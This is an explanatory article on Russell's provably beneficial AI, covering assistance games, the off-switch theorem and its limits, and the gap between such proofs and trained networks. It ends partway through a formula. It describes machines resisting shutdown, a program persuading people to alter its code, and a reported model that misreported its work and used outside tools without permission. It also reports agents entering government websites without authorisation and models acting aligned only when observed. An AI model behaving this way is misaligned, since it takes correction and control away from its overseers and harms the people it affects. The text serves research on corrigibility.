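# Provably beneficial AI and the doubts about proofs for deep learning

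## What Russell wants a theorem to guarantee

Provably beneficial AI is the research aim of designing machines so that a mathematical theorem, under stated assumptions, guarantees that people are better off with them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, set out the aim at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wants to rely mainly on proof and secondarily on testing. Many people who work on deep learning doubt that anyone can do this with the systems they build, because training sets a system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and no designer writes down how the system decides. Later work on guaranteed safe AI seeks narrower guarantees about what a system can do to its surroundings.

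### Machines with fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. A person specifies an objective, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out actions that achieve it. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell points out that economics, statistics and control theory also study how to achieve objectives but offer little insight into which objectives people really want.

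In a laboratory this does little harm. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview from that autumn, gives Russell's example of a robot that can only move around the lab. If someone orders it to the lift, people can foresee most of what will follow. A machine with many more options, acting in the wider world, is in the position of whoever granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. The wish was granted literally, so his food and family turned to gold too.

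Switching the machine off may not help. Russell adopts Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to stay running, since it cannot achieve the objective otherwise. A robot that fetches coffee could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, if it works out that it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The article speaks of human "values" where the later book mostly has "preferences", but the idea is the same:

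1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It has no innate wish to protect itself.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and may never become certain.
3. The machine learns about them from the choices that people make.

A machine of this kind plays an assistance game with a person, which Russell and colleagues also call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Only the person knows the reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, but the machine's payoff is the person's actual reward. The machine therefore has reason to watch the person, ask questions, and, according to a small theorem about off-switches, let the person turn it off.

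### What a proof settles

A theorem is an assertion precise enough to check. A proof derives it in logical steps from axioms, which the prover assumes. Russell's toy example in *Human Compatible* is 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, which follows almost at once from the definitions of integers and addition. Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than three and a half centuries to prove, but it also follows entirely from the axioms.

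In pure mathematics, a theorem's assumptions cause no trouble because mathematicians define the objects they reason about. But if a theorem about a machine depends on assumptions that are false in the real world, then, as Russell puts it, "you've proved something about an imaginary world".

Computer scientists already prove things about programs. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and then prove by logic that the program meets it in every case the specification covers. This is called formal verification, and a computer usually checks each step of the proof. The advantage is that a single proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, even when there are far too many to try one by one. Even a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs.

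The weak point is the specification. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, so a proof that it does would be sound but worthless. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

This is also why provably beneficial AI requires more than bug-free code. One could in principle verify every line of a standard-model machine and prove that it pursues its objective without error, but the objective could still be wrong, as Midas's wish was even though it was granted exactly. The conclusion of Russell's theorem therefore has to include the machine's value for people.

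### The template theorem

No such theorem exists yet for a capable machine, but Russell sketches the form it might take. The hypotheses describe a machine with certain components, connected in certain ways to each other and to the environment. Each component has a learning algorithm that optimises its own internal reward signal. Russell leaves the further conditions blank. The conclusion is that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour will be very nearly as valuable to humans as the best possible behaviour of any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities.

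Russell states this in words. Learning theorists would write it roughly as follows. Let V(M) be the value to people of what machine M does, and V* the highest value that any machine with the same resources could reach. Then for some small ε and δ,

P(V* − V(M) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Russell compares a machine with the best possible one because perfection is out of reach. Nobody expects a physical machine to play perfect Go in a practical amount of time, and perfect behaviour in the real world is harder still. The comparison also implies a limit on harm, though Russell does not spell this out. The same hardware could do nothing, so V* is at least the value of an idle machine. A machine that meets the bound can therefore leave people worse off than an idle one by at most ε, outside a fraction δ of cases. Because the scale of value runs down to human extinction, ε must be very small for this to be reassuring.

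The guarantee is probabilistic because the machine learns, and evidence can mislead any learner. Russell imagines a machine learning to play roulette when the ball lands on zero forty times in a row. The machine would reasonably conclude that somebody had rigged the wheel. The chance of such a run on a fair wheel with 37 pockets is less than one in 10^62 but still above zero, so δ must be above zero too.

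Russell mainly wants the result to hold however smart the components become. Unlike an ordinary safety certificate, which covers a product whose performance the examiners know, the template covers a design whose parts keep improving after they have been examined. Those parts maximize internal rewards that need not be related to human welfare, so most of the work in a real proof would be showing that maximizing them produces value for people.

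This is a much higher standard than the one in Russell's earlier article. In that article, a robot is provably beneficial if the person's expected reward is higher with the robot available than without it, whatever the person's reward function is, and Russell reports a proof only for "some cases". The book presents "provably beneficial" as "an aspiration rather than a promise" and says that researchers are a long way from proving anything like the template for intelligent machines in the real world.

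### How a sound proof can mislead

Russell spends more of the chapter's opening on what can go wrong with proofs than on their promise. In his leading example, a structural engineer may begin by assuming a beam that does not bend at all. No such beam exists, but the calculation is still useful if the forces it yields would bend a real steel beam only slightly. For a beam under heavy compression, the calculation can fail disastrously, because a slight bend creates sideways forces that bend the beam further until it gives way. The engineer then starts again, assuming a flexible beam of uniform stiffness. That beam does not exist either, since real beams have microscopic flaws that can grow into cracks, but the assumption may be close enough.

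Russell assumes a rational human for most of the chapter. He concedes that this is probably much worse than assuming a rigid beam, because people are not even close to rational. Some of the insights still hold if the person in the model behaves a little randomly, but he writes that it is far from clear what happens with the complexities of real people. Engineers also have long experience of when the rigid-beam assumption fails, while nobody has comparable experience with the assumptions behind a theorem on beneficial machines.

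In cryptography, the false assumption was hard to see. Researchers have proved many digital protocols secure, but attackers have still broken into the systems by listening to keyboards or measuring the voltage on a computer's power line. The proofs treated encryption as purely digital, but it takes place in a physical machine. Programmers now defend against these side-channel attacks with code that produces the same voltage fluctuations whatever the message.

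An AI system could also have side channels. Even if a designer proves that a learning program can never overwrite its own code, the program might still learn to persuade people to change the code for it. The theorem assumed that the machine was cleanly separated from its environment, but that environment includes people who can change the machine's code.

When a safety proof fails, Russell warns against rescuing it with a stronger assumption, such as that the program's code stays fixed. The design should change instead, so that the machine has no incentive to modify critical parts of itself. A successful proof also calls for suspicion, since it may depend on unrealistically strong assumptions or on too weak a definition of safety, as with the sorting routine.

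Russell makes some assumptions without much argument, which he calls OWMAWGH assumptions, for "otherwise we might as well go home". One is that the universe follows constant laws that a learner can partly discover. Another is that humans have roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future. The label fits the first assumption better than the second. If physics changed from day to day, no safety work would help. If human preferences were incoherent, or a machine could reshape them, the word "beneficial" in the theorem would lose its meaning, but it would still be worth preventing a machine from killing people. Russell treats changeable preferences as a serious philosophical challenge to the whole idea of beneficial AI.

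### What tests can establish

Part of the argument for proof is that tests are not enough. Testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain, because a test only shows how one system behaved in one set of circumstances. Russell says that testing a structure does not prove it will work in other circumstances, or that another copy will behave like the original.

Russell argued in September 2026 that the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million per year, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), which reports on an article in the Guardian. He contrasted this with the estimates of one in ten or one in five that he attributed to some AI executives. Showing by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is that low would require about 300 million system-years without a loss of control. Those years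 would also have to resemble future ones, which each new model makes less likely. Aviation regulators face a similar problem, and they accept engineering analysis alongside flight tests.

Still, tests do catch dangerous models, and they are available now. In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the decision a delay,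 whereas Zeff says OpenAI scrapped the release. It quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell commented, "I think it's about time."

OpenAI stopped a bad release without a theorem, so tests are useful despite their limits. But a model with a clean record may still be deceptive, even though one clear instance of deception is enough to show that a model deceives. Knowing that a model is worse than its predecessor also doesn't establish how safe the predecessor is. Some failures were reaching the outside world. NPR also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation.

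In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier helped develop Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that nobody can evaluate them while they believe they are unobserved. The researcher writes, "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If that is right, the arithmetic above overstates how much testing can show, because tests no longer sample how models behave when they think nobody is watching. This is one insider's judgement, and the Astra tests did catch a deceptive model, so tests can still detect some deception.

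### Certificates and definitions

OpenAI made the decision about Astra on its own. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) credited the company for it but objected that no private company should make that decision. Russell has argued the same for some time. In a statement to the US Senate, he said developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release. By June 2026, according to a summary by AInauten (2026), he wanted companies to need a licence before they even build frontier systems, as with nuclear power.

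*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Russell objected in September that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown allows, InternetUA reports. A new aircraft enters service only when it has passed its trials and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Russell did find some common ground in Amodei's idea that a model above a given level of capability should need certification against set safety criteria.

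A certificate of this kind is a looser requirement than the template theorem. Regulators certify aircraft largely on the basis of trials, and could in principle accept any evidence that was good enough. But tests alone cannot show that a system meets the one-in-100-million figure, which strengthens the case for proof. Before anyone can prove or certify that a system is safe, someone has to define "safe". Russell says in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that companies must prove their systems safe and useful to people, but admits that safety is hard to define exactly for AI, unlike for an aircraft.

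In his October interview, as reported by InternetUA, Russell calls perfect alignment unattainable and regrets that he started using the term in 2014, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want. This is consistent with his three principles, which never required perfect alignment or exact knowledge of human preferences. The machine in an assistance game is useful while still uncertain about those preferences, and the template allows for a shortfall of ε. Russell rejects the hope of getting the objective right once and then leaving the machine to pursue it. He does still need human preferences to be definite enough for V(M) to mean something.

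The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) hopes to find the definitions. It was founded in 2026 by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs (a way of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why), the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help start it. The founders take the history of cryptography as their model. Early ciphers were improvised, and people repeatedly broke and patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers wrote down exact definitions of security and invented tools, such as public-key encryption and digital signatures, that met those definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI. It also plans to prove that certain guarantees are impossible and to study whether guarantees survive when people combine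 parts into larger systems, which matters for Russell's template because it consists of connected components. When RESI described these plans, it had not yet chosen its working groups.

The analogy is fair about the order of work, which is to define first, then build, then prove. It is a weaker guide to how hard the definition will be. A cryptographer can define what it means for a cipher to keep a message secret without knowing anything about the sender's preferences, but a definition of benefit has to account for people's preferences and mistakes.

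## What the assistance-game theorems prove and assume

The template theorem is only a sketch, but researchers have proved smaller results about assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of these games.

A human and a robot share a world that is always in some state s. In each round both of them see s and choose actions, a^H and a^R. The next state depends on s and the two actions through a fixed probability distribution, and both players receive the same reward, r(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior, meaning a probability for each value that θ might have. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward,

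E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though nobody programmed either to do so. In an example Russell uses, Harriet values a paperclip at p cents and a staple at 100 − p. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If p is 45, Harriet on her own would make two staples, worth $1.10, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, her items are worth $1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50. She gives up 10 cents to gain 50. Counting both players' output, the two choices are worth the same when 92(100 − p) = 5,100, which puts p at about 44.6 cents. Harriet therefore makes two staples below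 that value, two paperclips above about 55.4 cents (by symmetry), and one of each in between.

The robot never learns p, but it acts as it would if it knew p, except when p is very close to a cut-off. Russell calls this robot provably beneficial to Harriet, under the stated assumptions and provided she plays correctly.

The main theorem in the 2016 paper is about computation. Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. They warn that the best pair of strategies represents what the person and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly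 beforehand, which they may not manage in practice.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, contains the result that bears most directly on safety. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

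In Russell's numerical version, the robot can book Harriet an expensive hotel and believes that U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If the robot waits, Harriet has a 40 percent chance of disliking the plan and switching the robot off, which is worth 0, and a 60 percent chance of approving, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

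The general proof is short. If Harriet always chooses correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage is the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]. For the hotel these are 18 and 8, so the robot gains 8 by waiting.

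This is a case of a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. The robot learns from Harriet's choice whether U is positive. It would learn nothing about U from a lightning strike that switched it off, so it would have good reason to guard against lightning.

The result assumes that the robot can get information from Harriet without burdening her. Russell notes that a robot which knows Harriet's time is valuable will bother her less. In the hotel example, it stops asking once the burden of a question on her exceeds 8 units of value.

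### When the human makes mistakes

A robot's incentive to defer to a human depends on how well the human chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car that is driving a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

Russell says that the robot defers less to an erratic Harriet but gives no figures. The following calculation, which is not Russell's, uses the hotel example to find the error rate above which the robot does better to book at once than to wait for her decision. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. If she always chose correctly, waiting would be worth 18 on average. If she always chose wrongly, she would block the good bookings and approve the bad ones, and waiting would be worth −8. Waiting is therefore worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e. This falls below 10, the value of booking at once,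 when e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31.

The robot tolerates almost one wrong answer in three, but this limit depends heavily on its confidence. If it believed that U lay between −10 and +90, the same calculation would give a limit of about 1.2 percent. It would then ignore a person who is right 98 times in 100, even if it had bad reasons for its confidence.

People also don't err at a constant rate. *The Off-Switch Game* models someone who mostly errs when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality. The robot's behaviour depends on only five statistics. But the robot still has to estimate those statistics, and it learns about Harriet's preferences and her mistakes from the same behaviour.

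Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her biases. They split a person into a reward function, which says what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Even if a machine knew what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour, given a suitable planner. She might want exactly what she does, want nothing and act that way regardless, or want the opposite and always choose the worst option.

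Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones, because the silly ones are among the simplest, and reversing both the reward function and the planner of the sensible explanation gives another that is about as simple. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* makes the similar point, without the formalism, that even with unlimited data and computing power, a machine needs a model of human error to work out what people want.

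For the off-switch game, this means that the robot cannot learn from scratch what pressing the switch signifies. If Harriet always chose the worse option, switching the robot off would be evidence that the hotel was good. The designer has to build in the assumption that she presses the switch because she objects. This seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But a theorem that uses such assumptions is only as reliable as the ones the designer supplies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models of human choice before a machine draws wrong conclusions about the reward.

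### When the prior leaves out the truth

A robot that learns by updating probabilities can never believe something to which it initially gave probability zero. Russell imagines a robot certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true value is 12. As evidence accumulates, the robot becomes increasingly sure that the value is 25. It ends up behaving like a standard-model machine with a wrong objective, and no longer asks permission or lets her turn it off.

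Russell's remedy is never to rule out a preference that is logically possible, which is hard to do. Harriet might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 at weekends, and no single number describes that. Or a robot that manages the climate might account for her preferences about sea level, rainfall and hurricanes but have no way to represent a preference about the colour of the sky. It would turn the sky orange if that helped slightly with the rest. The robot would need to allow for an unlimited number of unknown attributes and infer them when it could not otherwise explain her choices. Russell knew of no working example in 2019.

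The off-switch theorem assumes much less than a correct prior. The robot waits as long as it trusts Harriet's choice and gives some probability to U being negative, however wrong its other beliefs are. A robot that wrongly rules out negative values is dangerous because it expects no gain from waiting, so the slightest doubt about her judgement is enough to make it act.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary bug can do this. In its game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a programmer's sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That robot rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is, so it ignores both the human's advice and her order to shut down. In 5 percent of games the robot has the bug and θ is 1, and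 these games contribute −2.5 to her average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she is better off without the robot whatever strategy she uses.

The earlier theorems are still true, but they assume that the robot reasons from the correct reward function and prior. Carey also tries a robot that programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. With this robot, Harriet's counterpart in the game can earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the states in which the button works will do so, and the losses return. Carey still thinks it is better to rely on one small verified module than on an entire prior being free of errors. Verifying such a module is formal verification in the usual sense, and a much smaller job than proving that a machine is beneficial.

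### When the machine stops being uncertain

The incentive to wait comes from uncertainty, which learning reduces. If the hotel robot learned from experience that U lay between +5 and +15, waiting and booking would both be worth 10, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting to give the human a chance to switch it off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises an objection on this point in *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose a machine thinks that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which. It starts to pursue its favourite, and people move to switch it off. The machine infers that its favourite is wrong. Letting people shut it down and pursue the right function themselves now looks better than guessing between the other two. But the machine could also stay on, study people until it knows which function is right, and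 then pursue that one itself, probably more effectively than they could. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist being shut down.

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by waiting for Harriet. If it could instead learn U from her past bookings without reducing its payoff, it would earn 18 without giving her a chance to switch it off. This would be more than it would earn by waiting if she ever made mistakes.

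The obvious ways to keep the machine from learning enough to stop deferring have problems. Making human behaviour uninformative conflicts with the machine's reason for deferring. It defers only because it believes that what people do tracks what is good, and that belief makes their behaviour informative. If the machine is instead uncertain about something that no observation could settle, it averages over the possibilities and then acts as if it had a fixed objective.

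Russell had asked in *Human Compatible* whether the robot will eventually stop deferring, and he answered yes. If the robot's prior gives some probability to the human's true preferences, the robot becomes certain and is right, so the human never has a reason to switch it off. If the prior excludes those preferences, the robot may become certain and be wrong.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this briefly in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell rejected the charge that learning preferences only replaces the problem of specifying what people want with the problem of specifying how to find out. He argued that a programmer who cannot guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. He also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the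 original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads the machine to a utility function people do not want, it does not help that the machine learned it from them.

The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than their exchange suggests. Both accept that a machine with a good enough prior and a good enough model of human behaviour ends up doing what people want, and that one with a bad prior may end up resisting them. The objection shows that the machine's uncertainty can't be relied on to make up for mistakes in its prior. The off switch would be most useful when the designers have made such a mistake, but that is also when the machine may stop deferring to people. The theorem covers only a single decision, so it doesn't show how much time people would have to notice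 the mistake.

### When the machine knows more than the human

Harriet knows whether she wants the hotel, but with a more capable machine, the human may have to approve plans whose consequences only the machine can see. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, give each player only part of the information.

In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

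| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the human's approval, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that any code she has to approve is modern, and she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human can benefit from an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her, and the best assistant here does so.

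Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting remains optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's. If her observations add nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving her more information has no consistent effect on how often the assistant waits. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits when she sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing her the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then runs one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send messages can also make it wait less. In some games, one extra possible message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. If it can tell her everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again, though a real person may be unable to take in everything a capable machine has seen.

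In these games, the assistant avoids the off switch only when doing so serves the human. But she could not easily tell such an assistant from one with Carey's sign error, since both act without asking. This weakens the off switch as a safeguard even if every other assumption holds.

### Can anyone solve these games?

Reducing an assistance game to a POMDP makes it easier to solve, but POMDPs are still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the human has full information, and their method no longer requires her to be rational. Earlier work had dealt with fewer than 20 possible goals.

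*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scales assistance games to more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the player knows the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement-learning method failed here because most of the assistant's guesses are wrong early in training, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next moves, suggests actions, and estimates how well things are going. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built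 27 percent of the house, while the standard method built at most 7 percent.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to choose a model of the human. Simulated players that followed the rationality assumption, simply maximising reward, predicted real people's actions poorly. One completed 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25 percent. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

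Real players then tested the assistant. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in random order. Players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

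These experiments show that a machine can act helpfully while uncertain among an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had thought impractical. They do not test the off-switch theorem, because the game has no off switch, and the player's goal is always a house of the kind the assistant trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings, which they judged hard to apply to this game.

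The theorems about solving such games came a year later. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, study a human and an assistant who must learn to understand each other over T rounds of play. Their algorithms guarantee about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4) and so becomes negligible per round as T increases. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

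A guarantee of 63 percent falls far short of Russell's template, which requires behaviour very close in value to the best possible. The template compares a machine only with others that have the same computing power, so this shortfall does not refute it. The guarantee's conditions are more of a concern. The human has to follow an algorithm too. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions, an assumption that excludes manipulation. The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a game with 10^400 of them. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, get exact solutions by narrowing the problem to games in which the human's first action can reveal her goal, and test their method on a simple block-building task.

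Researchers have also begun to apply the framework to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed treating each chat message as a move in the game, with one model playing the user and another judging at the end whether the assistant had done what the user wanted. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive, since fooling the user would not fool the judge. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses such a game to decide when an assistant should ask for clarification. It describes the user's intent in ordinary language and assigns penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. Solving the game gives the best possible assistance to the simulated user, so its value to a real user depends on how closely the two match. Whether a network trained on such a game keeps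 playing it after training is a separate question.

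## Why proofs may not carry over to trained networks

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that alignment researchers should plan for "prosaic" AI, meaning a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built with known learning methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10 percent. It was also a practical place to start, because researchers already had the methods, while nobody could say what an undiscovered design would need. Work of this kind became known as prosaic alignment. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained networks, so any theorem meant to make them safe has to apply to such networks.

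The doubt that one can rests on three premises:

1. The theorems describe an agent that solves a stated problem, whereas training yields weights whose aims nobody stated.
2. Proofs about the weights themselves cost too much or establish too little.
3. Developers whose designs allow proofs will fall behind developers whose designs do not.

Prosaic alignment researchers disagree about how far proofs carry over to trained networks. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, called proving that an AI system is aligned or beneficial "basically impossible" in an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He still guessed that there was a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction by hostile AI even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, mainly because he expected failures to show up early and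 researchers to fix them.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, kept proof as the final goal. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022) lists what a permanent solution would need: a formal theory of alignment, a fair process for finding out what people value, training techniques, and tools to verify the result. Leike thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was probably the closest thing to such a theory, but that it did not meet most of his requirements, such as handling tasks the human cannot understand.

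### Aims that nobody stated

The robot in the off-switch game waits because waiting has the highest expected value. A network trained on the same game might wait for that reason, or it might have learned to wait whenever a red button is in view. The two networks would score equally well in training if every training example had a red button. The theorem covers only a system that waits because of the expected value.

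Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for weights that score well on an objective the designers chose. The search may find a network that is itself an optimiser, which evaluates possible actions against its own objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and they call the problem of matching its objective to the designers' objective inner alignment.

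Shah used noughts and crosses to explain the idea to AI Impacts. A search through programs that play the game first finds ones with simple rules, such as taking the centre square or blocking two in a row. Eventually it finds a program that plays out every possible continuation and picks a move that cannot lose. That program is an optimiser, although nobody set out to find one. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who pursue many other things.

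A network can pick up the wrong aim without being an optimiser in any strong sense. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still avoid obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end. During training, aiming for the coin and aiming for the end had earned the same reward.

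How much this matters to Russell's programme depends on how advanced AI is built. Rohin Shah, in a 2019 newsletter reviewing *Human Compatible*, noted that Russell expected several conceptual breakthroughs before machines reached human level. Inner alignment is a problem only for agents produced by a learning algorithm, and Shah suspected that it would not arise if AI progressed as Russell expected. Shah thought that learning alone might be enough to reach human level.

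One reply to the premise is that a gap between the stated objective and the learned one need not be catastrophic. Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with disastrously wrong goals by default. That may be a reason for optimism, but a theorem still does not apply to a network that fails to meet its assumptions.

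The other reply is to keep the decision procedure out of the weights. In AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, people wrote the search algorithm that chooses moves, and the network supplies predictions to it. A theorem could cover the search, leaving only the prediction errors to be bounded. This works less well for a language model that plans as it writes, because its weights also determine its choices.

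### The price of checking the weights

One could also prove things directly about a network's behavior, without determining its goals. The weights are known exactly, so this is an ordinary mathematical problem, though a very hard one.

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x. If x is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs x. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. But n neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

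Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no method can avoid this explosion in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. They showed how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Take the condition "a or not-b or c", where each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

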